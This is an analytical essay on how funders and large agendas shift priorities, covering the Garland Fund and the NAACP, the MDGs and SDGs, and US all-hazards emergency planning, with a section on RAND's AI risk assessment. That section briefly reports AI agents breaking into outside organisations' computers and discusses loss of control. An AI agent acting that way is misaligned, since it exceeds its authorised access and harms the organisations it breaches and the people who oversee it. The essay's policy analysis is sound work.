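A much more important question is who put schools at the centre of the 1930 plan. Historians had credited a memorandum from White, but Francis makes an important correction by showing that Ernst had told White what kind of document to write. Still, Tushnet found the course of the discussions unclear, and White's letters mention conversations in the NAACP's office that nobody seems to have written down. Francis's source for the decision to begin with school funding is a June 1930 document by Johnson, who may have been recording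 a choice that others had made, or may have agreed with it. Johnson's own notes from that spring, if any survive, would be more useful than another reading of the grant proposal.

The labour argument is harder to judge. Witt takes it as evidence of what the NAACP's leaders believed, but they made it to directors who had complained that the NAACP had no labour programme, and applicants tend to tell funders what they want to hear. Johnson had made a similar argument for Black schools in a letter of December 1924, well before the Fund designed its own programme, which suggests that he meant at least some of it, although that letter was also addressed to the Fund.

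Francis and Witt also use different standards. By Francis's definition, a funder that presses an organisation into changing its decisions has captured it to some degree, even if the organisation has good reasons to agree. But the Garland Fund's main priority was organised labour, and the plan called for its directors to stop funding unions and pay for the NAACP's lawsuits instead. By the narrower standard of agenda capture, the Fund gave up at least as much of its agenda as it imposed.

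The table suggests a way to reconcile much of the evidence. School funding was already the last of Johnson's five recommendations in 1924, and over several years the Fund made it the main one. This is the second kind of capture Francis describes, in which a funder raises one existing goal above the rest. It is difficult to detect because the organisation can truthfully say that it always had this goal.

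### After the money ran out

The Depression destroyed much of the Fund's wealth, and in 1931 Baldwin told the NAACP that the Fund could not pay the full $100,000. The Fund eventually paid barely $30,000, roughly what it had given the NAACP between 1925 and 1929. White protested in 1933 when the revised plan dropped subjects the NAACP cared about. A year later Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new full-time lawyer, decided that $10,000 was too little to fight segregation in both schools and transport, and chose schools.

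The campaign continued for two decades after that. If the NAACP's leaders had wanted only the money, they could have returned to their old priorities when most of it failed to arrive. Their persistence is some evidence that they had come to believe in the plan, though it may also show how hard it is for an organisation to change course once it has hired lawyers and begun cases. Tushnet credits the campaign's success mainly to the dedication and skill of White, Houston and Thurgood Marshall, who later led the legal work. Francis's claim that *Brown* would never have happened without the Fund is therefore too strong, but it would be equally hard to prove that the NAACP would have kept the fight against lynching as its top priority without the grant.

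Even the legal strategy changed after the Fund made its initial choice. Nathan Margold, the lawyer hired with the grant, advised against suing for equal funding district by district, because the NAACP would need thousands of cases and white officials would evade each ruling. He thought ending compulsory separation would make it harder for officials to allocate money by race. Houston nevertheless sued over teachers' pay and school facilities, as well as over segregation at universities. The NAACP did not attack segregation in all public schools until later.

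*Brown* transformed constitutional law but did not achieve all its planners hoped. White families moved to private schools or white districts, and Witt cites estimates that desegregation displaced nearly 40,000 Black teachers over the next 25 years. These results can't settle whether the Fund captured the NAACP in 1930, because a funder can override a movement's leaders and still choose a cause that does great good.

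The NAACP had much less success with its older aim, a federal law against lynching. It tried again in the 1930s to get one through Congress, with most of its resources committed elsewhere, and failed. More money might not have helped, since the Dyer bill had failed despite the advertisements the Fund paid for. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

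## From the Millennium to the Sustainable Development Goals

In 2015 the members of the United Nations replaced the Millennium Development Goals, a short list of priorities that aid donors had done much to shape, with the far longer Sustainable Development Goals. The 2001 goals were mostly about extreme poverty, hunger, disease and schooling. The new goals, which run to 2030, keep those subjects and add many others, including inequality, climate change, cities and justice. Critics predicted at the time that the poorest people would lose out. Eleven years later there is enough evidence to check that prediction, at least roughly.

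### From 8 goals to 17

The short list of development targets began with donors. In 1996 the aid committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, picked a few targets from a decade of UN conferences. In 2000 heads of state copied the committee's numerical targets into the UN's Millennium Declaration, which also covered human rights, reform of the Security Council and the Olympic Truce, as Charles Kenny recounts in the Center for Global Development's *MDGs to SDGs* (2015).

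A summit declaration has a shelf life of about six months, according to *Are the SDGs a major reboot or a sequel to the MDGs?* (Vandemoortele, 2015). Jan Vandemoortele and other UN experts met with OECD colleagues in 2001 to keep the Millennium Declaration from being forgotten. They took 18 targets from it word for word, grouped them under eight goals and added 48 indicators for measuring progress. Later versions have 21 targets. The group preferred clear, measurable targets, so it left out human rights and the Security Council.

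The donors took these targets from agreements governments had already made at the conferences. But a small group of officials chose which of the many promises the world would track, which is a form of drafting control.

The long list of Sustainable Development Goals began with Paula Caballero, a Colombian official who proposed a new set of goals before the UN's 2012 Rio conference. Fukuda-Parr (2022), in *Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and the Promise of a Transformative Agenda*, describes strong resistance to the idea. Many people thought it would undermine the unfinished work on the Millennium Development Goals, and developing countries feared that goals for every country would cost them cheap finance. Some people in both rich and poor countries therefore worried about dilution.

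Two groups then wrote competing drafts. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, whose co-chairs included Britain's prime minister, proposed 12 goals in May 2013. Donors had considerable influence on its work because they paid for much of the process and their think tanks supplied much of the analysis. The other group, the General Assembly's Open Working Group, had 30 seats for governments and held 14 sessions between March 2013 and July 2014. Its meetings were public, and campaigners and businesses could meet the co-chairs every morning. It proposed 17 goals and 169 targets.

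Fukuda-Parr writes that in the Open Working Group "the co-chairs held the pen". Under the UN's usual procedure, the secretariat would have supplied the first draft, and she thinks it could well have used the panel's 12 goals. Kenny reports that by late 2014 governments were willing to adjust the working group's targets but not to reopen its goals. The length of the final list therefore depended partly on whose draft came first, as one would expect from Romer and Rosenthal's model.

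| | Millennium Goals | Sustainable Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2015 | 2030 |
| Goals | 8 | 17 |
| Targets | 18, later 21 | 169 |
| Length | About 300 words | About 5,000 words |
| Countries with targets to meet | Mainly developing ones | All |
| Extreme poverty | Halve it | End it |
| Deaths of mothers in childbirth | Cut by three quarters | Fewer than 70 per 100,000 births |

### The charge of dilution

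In *The 169 Commandments* (2015), The Economist warned that the sprawling draft of the goals was "being set up to fail" and would betray the world's poorest people. It complained that every lobby group had added its own special interest. The economist William Easterly objected that the goals had "both too many items and too little content for each one" (quoted in Devpolicy's *Easterly on the SDGs*, 2015). *Sustainable Development Goals Offer Something for Everyone--and Will Not Work*, an essay in Scientific American, warned that without priorities the goals could encourage business as usual.

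Campaigners and friendly politicians could press for aid by pointing to the Millennium Goals as a short programme, with deadlines, that every government had accepted. Kenny thought the longer list, which covers poaching, tourism and traffic accidents, would be much less useful for this. He also noticed that long lists tend to grow. Nutrition appeared only once in the working group's targets, and some nutrition campaigners called for more mentions because a single one no longer seemed to show that a subject mattered. If every group reasons this way, each needs more mentions to stay as prominent as before.

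Easterly objects to both the number of items and their vagueness, and Vandemoortele's count helps to separate the two objections. Vandemoortele requires a proper target to have a number, a deadline and a well-defined subject. The target for maternal deaths has all three, but the promise to "substantially reduce corruption and bribery" has none. He finds fewer than 30 concrete targets among the 169, and most of them concern poverty, hunger, maternal and child survival, safe water, education and gender equality.

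These are the old subjects, which lost most of their share of the text but kept their numbers and dates, and some of their targets became more demanding. The vagueness mainly affected the new subjects, whose supporters had got them onto the list but had secured few measurable targets. Almost the reverse happened in the AI summit declarations, where the founding subject lost its specific wording.

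Some critics of the list did not want a shorter one. *The New Global Goals Spell the End of Kinky Development* (2015), also from the Center for Global Development, calls the goals "both worthless and yet worth it" and favors them over another round of narrow goals with a low bar. According to Brookings' *I expect great outcomes from the Sustainable Development Goals*, Homi Kharas told Easterly that neither of their opinions mattered as much as "whether anything actually changes".

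### What the short list left out

Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, a former director of the UN's Human Development Reports, thinks the main weakness of the Millennium Goals was the simplicity that critics of the Sustainable Development Goals missed. In *SDGs*, she calls the Millennium Goals an aid agenda, which ministers in donor countries wanted because the end of the Cold War had left aid without a clear purpose. Nobody would disagree with what was on the list, she writes, but it omitted inequality, unemployment, climate change, migration and unstable financial markets. It treated development as meeting basic needs and included little about why people lacked them.

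Vandemoortele replies in effect that his group never meant to write an agenda for all of development. Both can be right, since a list meant as a reminder may still end up directing policy. During the Millennium period, aid shifted heavily towards health and other social services, while support for industry and other productive sectors declined. Kenny takes the shift towards health and education as a sign that the goals had some effect. Somebody who thinks poor countries most need industry and jobs would see in the same figures a narrow list displacing something important.

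Fukuda-Parr also considers the targets unfair to the countries furthest behind. Suppose one country reduces deaths of young children from 240 to 120 per 1,000 births, and another reduces them from 30 to 10. The first has prevented six times as many deaths per 1,000 births, but only the second has met a target of cutting the rate by two thirds.

The Millennium Development Goals omitted climate change, but one of the eight was about the environment. The countries that adopted the goals made little progress on that one. Another goal covered trade, aid and technology, but Fukuda-Parr points out that nobody championed it. Being on a short list was evidently not enough to get a subject attention.

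A place on the longer list did not guarantee that a goal would be measured as its supporters wanted, either. Supporters of a goal on inequality secured it despite objections from Britain and other rich countries. Several delegations and campaign groups then asked the statisticians choosing the indicators to include one for the gap between the richest and the poorest. They were too late, because the working group had already defined the target by comparing the income growth of the poorest 40% with the national average.

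Because of the measure chosen, a country can meet the target even as the gap between its richest and poorest widens. Suppose the poorest 40% of people receive 20% of income, the richest 10% receive 30% and everyone else receives 50%. Over several years, the income of the poorest group grows by 12%, that of the richest by 25%, and that of the people in between hardly at all. Total income grows by 10%, so the country has met the target because the income of the poorest grew faster than the average. Yet the richest 10% now receive 1.67 times as much as the poorest 40%, up from 1.5 times. Fukuda-Parr believes that indicators weakened the targets in this way across the whole list.

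### How much the short list achieved

The case against a longer list assumes that the shorter one worked. The most favourable evidence comes from *Change of pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2018), which compared developing countries' rates of progress before and after 2000 and estimated that the acceleration saved between 20.9 million and 30.3 million lives by 2015. About two thirds of these were in sub-Saharan Africa, so China's growth alone does not explain the result.

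The lives saved include those of 9.7 million to 18.7 million children, 7.7 million people through better treatment of HIV/AIDS, about 3.2 million people with tuberculosis and up to 657,000 mothers, according to Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*. At least 74 million more children finished primary school than earlier trends implied. Results for hunger, water and sanitation were mixed, and progress on environmental indicators did not generally speed up.

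The wide range for children comes from the choice of baseline. One estimate assumes that each country would have continued at its average pace for 1990 to 2000, and the other at its pace for 1996 to 2001. Suppose, for example, that a country had 100,000 child deaths in 2000, and that deaths then fell by 4% a year until 2015. If they would otherwise have fallen by 2% a year, the acceleration prevented about 182,000 deaths. If they would have fallen by 3%, it prevented about 87,000. In McArthur and Rasmussen's results, the later baseline also cuts the estimate of children's lives saved by almost half, which suggests that progress was already speeding up before anyone had written the Millennium Goals.

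Neither baseline can show what caused the acceleration. McArthur and Rasmussen (2017) say in *Change of Pace*, the working paper that preceded the article, that they did not test for causality and that their study should not be read as a formal assessment of the goals' impact. (They also disclose that McArthur once managed the UN project that advised on achieving the goals.) New health institutions, private philanthropy and medical research all expanded in the same years. The goals may have encouraged some of that expansion, but much of it could have happened anyway.

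Kenny is more sceptical. With Andy Sumner he projected earlier trends forward to 2010 and found that developing countries had done only slightly better than expected. Child mortality was 5.1% rather than the projected 5.4%, for example, and 81% of children were in primary education rather than 76%. Kenny also cites Howard Friedman, who found that about a third of the indicators he studied had accelerated before 2001, and that about half did not change pace between 1992 and 2008.

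The Economist credited the Millennium Goals with shaming countries into providing clean water, but McArthur and Rasmussen found that access to water mostly kept improving at its earlier pace. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, went further and said the goals had helped to lift more than a billion people out of extreme poverty. The Center for Global Development's *The MDG Report* (2015) criticised this as taking far more credit than was due.

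There is better evidence that the short list affected aid. Donors' aid spending rose from 0.21% of their combined GDP in 2001 to 0.32% in 2010, and sub-Saharan Africa's share of aid rose from under 20% to nearly 35% in five years. Kenny acknowledges that the September 11 attacks and the wars that followed also increased support for aid. He and Sarah Dykstra found no significant link between the amount of aid a country received and its progress on most of the goals.

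He concludes that the goals probably had only a marginal effect, but that even this would have been well worth having. At the death rates of 2000, a 1% reduction in child mortality meant 97,000 fewer deaths a year. This also limits the case against the longer list, because if the first set of goals made only a small difference, a worse set could not lose much more than that, though the loss could still be tens of thousands of children's lives a year.

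### How governments chose among the goals

UN members declared all 17 goals indivisible and equally important. Forestier and Kim (2020), in *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, analysed the voluntary progress reports of 19 governments and found that the governments favoured some goals over others in practice. Countries that lack guidance may choose goals based on their existing plans or short-term worries, according to *Prioritisation of SDGs*, GLOBALGOALS's summary of the research behind the article. International organisations can also influence which projects go ahead, because they have money and authority.

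Forestier and Kim worry that this selection will slow overall progress, but Vandemoortele wanted each country to choose the goals that suited it, provided that civil society, unions and others had a say as well as the government. Selection could even protect the original priorities, because a poor country can put child survival first under 17 goals as easily as under eight, without other governments' agreement.

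The subjects that governments skip are mostly the newer ones. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* counted how many of 45 national reports dealt with each goal. Health, education and gender equality each appeared in 44, and poverty in 42. The goals covered least often were oceans, with 33, and sustainable consumption, with 37. Landlocked countries may explain some of the gap for oceans, but goals on the environment and inequality generally came last. Fukuda-Parr had feared in 2015 that this part of the agenda would suffer if governments chose among the goals. The counts measure only whether a government mentioned a goal, which it can do without acting on it.

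The Sustainable Development Goals seem to have had little effect on funding in either direction. A review of more than 3,000 studies, which Fukuda-Parr summarises, found that the goals had mostly changed how people talk about development. The institutions and policies that did change tended to be those of local governments, small businesses and civil society groups. The reviewers found little evidence that national governments had moved substantial funds because of the goals.

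That finding disappoints those who hoped the longer list would transform development, but it also makes it unlikely that governments moved large sums from child survival to the new goals. The critics' strongest remaining argument is that another short list might have attracted aid that the long one did not. The review couldn't detect such a loss, and it covers only research published up to April 2021.

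### The original priorities since 2015

According to the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), the world is on track to meet 15% of the 139 targets with trend data and is making moderate progress on another 21%. It is making little or no progress on 49%, and is further from the target than in 2015 on the remaining 15%. The other 30 targets have no trend data.

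An overall score like this can't show whether the original priorities suffered, because it mixes them with everything else. It also depends on how ambitious the targets are. A country that halves its extreme poverty meets the old target but misses the new one. The figures for individual subjects are more useful.

| | 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | Nearly 14% | 10% (2026, projected) |
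| Undernourished people | 7.7% | 8.2% (2024) |
| Deaths of children under five | 6.1 million | 4.9 million (2024) |
| Mothers' deaths per 100,000 births | 228 | 197 (2023) |
| Malaria cases per 1,000 people at risk | 59 | 64 (2024) |

Child mortality is the most worrying case for defenders of the longer list. The rate fell by 13% between 2015 and 2024, or about 1.5% a year. Kenny's rounded figures for developing countries imply a fall of about 2.8% a year between 1980 and 2000, before either set of goals existed. The two figures cover slightly different populations, but the slowdown looks real. Earlier success may explain part of it, since 134 countries have already met the 2030 target and the remaining deaths are probably harder to prevent. Figures for only 2015 and 2024 also can't show whether the slowdown began in 2016 or with the pandemic.

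The timing is clearer for poverty. The share of people in extreme poverty fell by roughly three percentage points between 2015 and 2019, when the new goals were already in force. It jumped in 2020, began to fall again in 2022, and by 2026 was only about one point lower than in 2019. If the number of goals had been the main problem, progress should have weakened before the pandemic, but the UN describes a steady decline in extreme poverty until then. It attributes the weak progress over the whole decade to the pandemic, slow economic growth, debt, conflict and extreme weather. The UN is unlikely to blame its own goals, but the dates support its explanation in the case of poverty.

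HIV and malaria give another reason for doubt. They fall under the same target, so they had the same deadline and competed with the same 168 other targets. New HIV infections fell by 30% between 2015 and 2024, while the malaria rate rose by about 8%. The long list of targets might have slowed progress against both diseases, but it can't explain why one fell and the other rose.

Among the issues added in the second list, the share of people who use the internet rose from 40% to 74%, although the goals probably had little to do with it. Gender equality has been on both lists, yet none of its targets are on track, according to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026).

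### Lost share and lost money

Total aid fell by 6.1% in 2024 and by a further 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, which left it about 28% below its 2023 level. Poorer countries owed foreign lenders a record $8.9 trillion in 2024. A shorter list of goals would not have cancelled the debt or prevented the pandemic.

Grants aimed at reducing poverty fell by 8.7% in 2024, to $19.1 billion, according to the UN. Had they kept their share of total aid, they would have fallen by 6.1%. If the two percentages use the same price basis, about 70% of the decline came from the fall in total aid and about 30% from poverty's smaller share of it. Figures for a single year, nine years after governments adopted the goals, are thin evidence of the goals' effect.

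The longer list might still have made the cuts easier, because it left campaigners without the simple programme that Kenny admired. But a short list did not make governments willing to spend more in the 1990s. Aid was already falling when the OECD published its brief, numbered targets in 1996, and it kept falling for another five years. It recovered only after 2001, when donors had the Millennium Goals and several other reasons to spend more. A short list may still help a willing government justify its aid budget.

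The evidence therefore supports only part of the charge. The original priorities lost most of their share of the list, and progress on several of them has been poor since 2015. The number of goals may have caused the poor progress, but this is unproven, and the pandemic, debt and aid cuts explain more of the timing. The best further evidence would be yearly figures on aid for child survival and extreme poverty, in dollars and as a share of total aid. If both the amount and the share began to fall in 2016 or 2017, before the pandemic and while total aid did not fall, the critics would have a much stronger case.

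## All-hazards planning in emergency management and health security

All-hazards planning means preparing one set of general capacities for every kind of emergency instead of writing a separate plan for each threat. The same ambulance service, for example, can respond to a flood, a train crash or a bombing. If this works as intended, planners can add a danger to the agenda without taking much away from the others. They can therefore avoid some of the argument that development officials had over how many priorities they could add before the original ones suffered.

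The United States has tried both all-hazards planning and its opposite. After 2001, a single threat, terrorism, took over much of a broad agenda, which is the reverse of priority dilution.

### What emergencies have in common

By 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had worked out what America's firefighters, police and medical crews should be able to do. Its planners imagined 15 disasters and listed more than 1,600 tasks those disasters would require. They picked about 300 critical tasks and grouped them into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue. DHS officials found that crews would have to perform about 80% of the tasks whatever the disaster.

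The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, then checked which capabilities served which hazards. The table gives the results from its *Homeland Security* (2005).

| Stage | Useful in any emergency | Specific to terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| All stages (planning, communications) | 2 | 0 |
| Prevention | 0 | 5 |
| Protection | 4 | 1 |
| Response | 21 | 0 |
| Recovery | 3 | 0 |

One expert told the auditors that responders at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 had to handle a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control at once, all of them familiar jobs. Hospitals also face similar problems in different emergencies. After the attack on the World Trade Center, uninjured but worried people seeking treatment outnumbered smoke inhalation patients by about 15 to 1. A public health official expected much the same in an outbreak of a frightening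 disease.

This overlap does not extend to prevention. The intelligence work that helps police arrest a bomber before an attack has little use against hurricanes or other hazards. The argument for all-hazards planning is therefore strong for dealing with disasters once they begin but weak for preventing them.

### What routine emergencies don't test

Even in the response stage, an extreme event may need far more of everything at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 hospital beds and 900 are usually full. If a bad winter brings 60 extra patients and a train crash brings 30 in the same week, the 100 spare beds are enough. Then a pandemic brings 2,000 patients, and the spare beds cover 5% of the need. The city's experience would not have warned its planners, because the spare beds had been enough in every previous emergency.

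Some extreme events also require equipment or skills that routine events never do. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, an ability with little use against other risks. Emergency managers can't rely on experience to prepare for such events either. The RAND study estimates that a volcanic supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, so a manager with a 30-year career has roughly a 0.2% chance of seeing one anywhere in the world.

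An all-hazards plan can hide this problem. An official who asks whether the government is ready for an extreme threat will hear that the general plan covers it, although nobody has tried the plan at that scale. The threat then stays on the agenda in name, much as safety did in Paris, where it was part of one of five tracks.

### From nuclear shelters to hurricanes

American emergency management initially focused on one catastrophe, a Soviet nuclear attack, for which federal civil defence officials planned shelters and evacuations in the 1950s. Natural disasters got much less organised attention, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* describes the response to them before 1979 as largely disorganised and reactive. During the 1970s, the federal government began to let states use civil defence resources for floods and storms too. In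 1979, President Jimmy Carter combined civil defence and disaster relief in the new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

Preparing for nuclear war remained a large part of FEMA's work in the 1980s. In 1992, the agency drew fierce criticism for its slow response to Hurricane Andrew. James Lee Witt took over the next year and shifted its focus to natural disasters. In 1994, Congress repealed the civil defence law and moved its remaining provisions into the general disaster law.

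The founding concern had become one hazard among many. This was probably reasonable with the Soviet Union gone, but nuclear weapons remained, and Willis and colleagues think the risk of nuclear war is now rising. They list measures for reducing its effects, including shelters, evacuation and stockpiles of food and medicine, much of which a civil defence official of the 1950s would recognise. They add that the ability to evacuate and shelter people would also help after a small asteroid impact or near an erupting supervolcano. Civil defence planners had therefore been building some general capacity, though they were thinking about only one threat.

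### Terrorism after 2001

FEMA's all-hazards approach already included terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Afterwards the agency lost its independence and became part of the new DHS. In 2003 President George W. Bush issued two directives that required an all-hazards approach to emergencies, one of which placed special emphasis on terrorism.

The department's main policy documents followed the all-hazards instruction. GAO found that they consistently covered accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks, and used neutral terms such as "incident management". The emphasis on terrorism was much clearer in the 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were attacks. The attacks involved threats including a nuclear bomb, anthrax, plague, nerve gas and the deliberate spread of foot-and-mouth disease. The other three scenarios were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

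DHS officials responded that the White House's Homeland Security Council had chosen the scenarios to find out what crews needed to be able to do, so it left out floods and industrial accidents, which crews already knew how to handle. Officials looked at consequences instead of probabilities because nobody could say how likely a terrorist attack was. This worked fairly well for finding gaps, since the scenarios produced a list of mostly general capabilities even though most of them involved terrorism. GAO objected that the department also needed to decide which gaps to fund first, and it couldn't do that with a list that ignored probability.

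Meanwhile, Congress had already decided where most of the money should go.

| DHS grants to first responders | 2005 | Proposed for 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes focused on terrorism | $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| All-hazards programmes | $960 million | $720 million |
| All-hazards share | 29% | 22% |

Combined funding for the two largest terrorism programmes had grown from about $130 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion. The all-hazards programmes also grew over the same period, but more slowly, so until 2005 their share of funding fell even though the amount did not. The 2006 proposal would have cut their funding by a quarter, with grants to fire departments falling from $715 million to $500 million.

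GAO interviewed 69 local first responder departments, and 31 of the 39 that answered the question disagreed that federal training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face a hurricane, flood or wildfire than a terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction. The officials preferred equipment they could use every week, partly because crews stay familiar with it and partly because specialised gear ends up "rotting on the shelf", as one of them put it. GAO did not choose the departments at random, so these numbers may not hold for the whole country.

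The department replied that its rules had always allowed equipment to serve two purposes, but Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), a news report on the audit, says that DHS officials agreed to shift their focus only that year, after complaints. Either way, the displacement was smaller than it appears from the budget headings, because some equipment bought with terrorism grants, such as a fire department's radio, would also work in a flood. Grants for gathering intelligence on terrorists did nothing for flood victims.

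In the United States after 2001, policy documents kept the all-hazards wording while most of the money went to preparing for terrorism, so comparing the documents alone would have missed the change. Almost the opposite happened with the AI summits. Governments removed safety from the shared text, but the British institute kept studying it.

GAO released its audit on 11 August 2005. Eighteen days later, Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. Nextgov predicted years of debate over how much DHS's policies had helped or hindered response crews.

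Katrina is weaker evidence against the emphasis on terrorism than it first appears. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, and in July 2004 officials had rehearsed a very similar flood of New Orleans in an exercise called Hurricane Pam. Gulf Coast crews also had long experience with ordinary hurricanes, but it did not prepare them for one that flooded much of a city. To show that counterterrorism spending made things worse, one would need to know what Louisiana would have bought with more flexible grants and whether it would have arrived in time.

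The emphasis on terrorism was not obviously a mistake. The September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people, and Congress had good reason to think it had underestimated the threat.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In 2022 Congress tried to give extreme events a separate place within the all-hazards system. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), which Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced that June, aimed to establish an interagency committee on such events. The version that passed in December assigns the work to the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, in coordination with other agencies, and gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate it.

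One of the law's two main parts is an assessment of risks that could seriously harm or end civilisation, including very unlikely ones. Officials must consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies, the category that covers AI.

The other part is an annex to the government's emergency plans. It must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the annex to assume that several kinds of infrastructure, possibly including power, water and hospitals, have failed together, that state and local governments are equally affected or barely functioning, and that the armed forces are fighting somewhere or can't offer much help for another reason.

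These assumptions address the weakness in the hospital example. The annex applies whether the power is off because of a solar storm, a war or an AI-assisted cyberattack, but it is specific about scale and rules out the usual solution of asking the next level of government for help.

The deadlines are much weaker. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the section on the annex sets no deadline for adding it, so if FEMA never adds it, the exercise and the report never fall due.

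PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security* reproduces the rule that the assessment was first due within a year of December 2022 and then every ten years. That interval is sensible for supervolcanoes but too long for AI. The next assessment is not required until 2033, and anyone relying on the first one will be using evidence from before the AI agent incidents of 2026.

### RAND's assessment and its treatment of AI

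RAND carried out the assessment for DHS and FEMA and published it in 2024. Congress had asked for estimates of the total risk over 30 years. Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was good enough to judge the likelihood only for asteroids and supervolcanoes, and that uncertainty ruled out a reliable figure for the rest. These are some of their findings on likelihood, with their suggestions for response and recovery:

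| Danger | Likelihood | Response and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | "Not applicable" |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Stockpile food and medical supplies, keep government running |
| Severe pandemic | Natural ones rising, engineered ones hard to assess | Develop medicines and vaccines faster, communicate better |
| Extreme climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Expand existing measures |
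| Large asteroid | About once in 10 million years | Evacuate people, coordinate planetary defence |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Evacuate people, replace lost resources |

AI is the only danger on the list without suggestions for response and recovery. Willis and colleagues explain that nobody knows enough about how an AI catastrophe would happen or what its effects would be to suggest any. Their suggestions for AI apply earlier: building safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems in use, and being able to roll them back.

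Uncertainty about likelihood can't be the whole reason, because estimates for nuclear war also vary enormously. The difference is that planners can picture the aftermath of a nuclear war and know that survivors would need food. But Willis and colleagues conclude that one of AI's main effects is to worsen existing dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war. If an AI model helped someone create a pathogen, doctors would need the same vaccines and protective equipment as in any other pandemic. For that part of the risk, the suggestions in the other rows of the table still apply.

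"Not applicable" makes more sense for loss of control, at least given the evidence available in 2024. Since then, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside organisations' computers. These incidents give planners a small-scale example of what a response would involve. Somebody has to notice the agent, cut off its access and find out what it did. FEMA's crews don't have these skills, and it isn't clear who in government should have them.

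Later work has continued to concentrate on prevention. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts on the most promising ways to make AI catastrophes less likely, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the others' views between rounds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, treats AI largely as worsening existing risks, including cyberattacks and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

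Covering AI alongside five other dangers does not seem to have weakened the 2024 assessment's treatment of it. AI had its own chapter, and the comparison made the missing response plans easy to see. Willis and colleagues also found that poor progress on human development, such as the weak results of the Sustainable Development Goals, increases several of the risks, because unstable societies are more prone to conflict and less able to cooperate. If they are right, some of the spending that looks like a distraction from catastrophic risk reduces it, though probably more slowly and less directly than a measure aimed at the risk itself.

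### A retreat from all hazards

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to review preparedness policy and "move away from an all-hazards approach". His order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, also called for a National Risk Register that would quantify natural and deliberate threats to infrastructure and guide federal budgets.

A register of this kind could address GAO's old complaint that the government was funding preparedness without ranking the risks. But budget officials may favour dangers with reliable numbers. Hurricanes have a long record, while Willis and colleagues could not estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Officials would have to guess a figure for AI or leave it out, and either choice could affect funding for AI preparedness for years.

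Others in Washington have kept the older approach. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's reform bill, the *FEMA Act of 2025* (2025), describes FEMA's mission as reducing losses from "all hazards". The council that Trump appointed to review the agency does the same in its final report, which it approved on 7 May 2026.

That council nevertheless wants FEMA to do less. It recommends that states lead disaster response, that FEMA cut its staff, and that the damage required before the federal government helps pay for rebuilding be raised. The current guideline is $1.97 of damage per resident, or about $9.9 million in a state of five million people. According to the National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026), supporters said that a higher figure would direct federal aid towards "truly catastrophic events",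 but small and rural communities could find it harder to qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes that GAO and FEMA itself have judged the thresholds too low.

There is a good case that an all-hazards mandate dilutes priorities. The number and variety of incidents that FEMA supports have grown, and the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* mentions immigration as one reason. An agency responsible for all hazards has trouble refusing work, and each new job takes staff who might otherwise plan for a catastrophe.

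But smaller disasters are also where federal and state officials get to know each other and find out which procedures don't work. If the federal government stays out of them, it may save money for a catastrophe but have less practice when one comes. Exercises could replace some of that practice. The FEMA Review Council asked for standards on catastrophic planning and exercises, according to *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) from the NSDA, an association of local special districts.

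### Biodefence and the health regulations

Health security went through a similar change of focus after the autumn of 2001, when somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians and five people died. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from under $1 billion a year to several billion. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines and vaccines against biological and other weapons. Many of these products would have no use in an ordinary year.

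The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 widened the programme. It put one senior health official in charge of preparing for every kind of medical emergency and created an agency, BARDA, to help companies develop drugs and vaccines for natural outbreaks as well as attacks. BARDA later paid for much of the development of America's Covid-19 vaccines. It is probably the best example of an all-hazards capacity helping in an extreme event, since nobody had designed the agency with a coronavirus in mind.

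The wider remit did not protect funding. The main federal grant for state and local health preparedness fell from about $940 million in 2002 to less than $700 million by the late 2010s, and inflation made the real cut larger. Memories of the anthrax letters were fading and Congress was cutting budgets generally, so the timing does not suggest that new hazards crowded out the old one. The national stockpile also distributed most of its N95 masks during the influenza pandemic of 2009 and had not properly replaced them by 2020. Even equipment as widely useful as masks can run short between emergencies.

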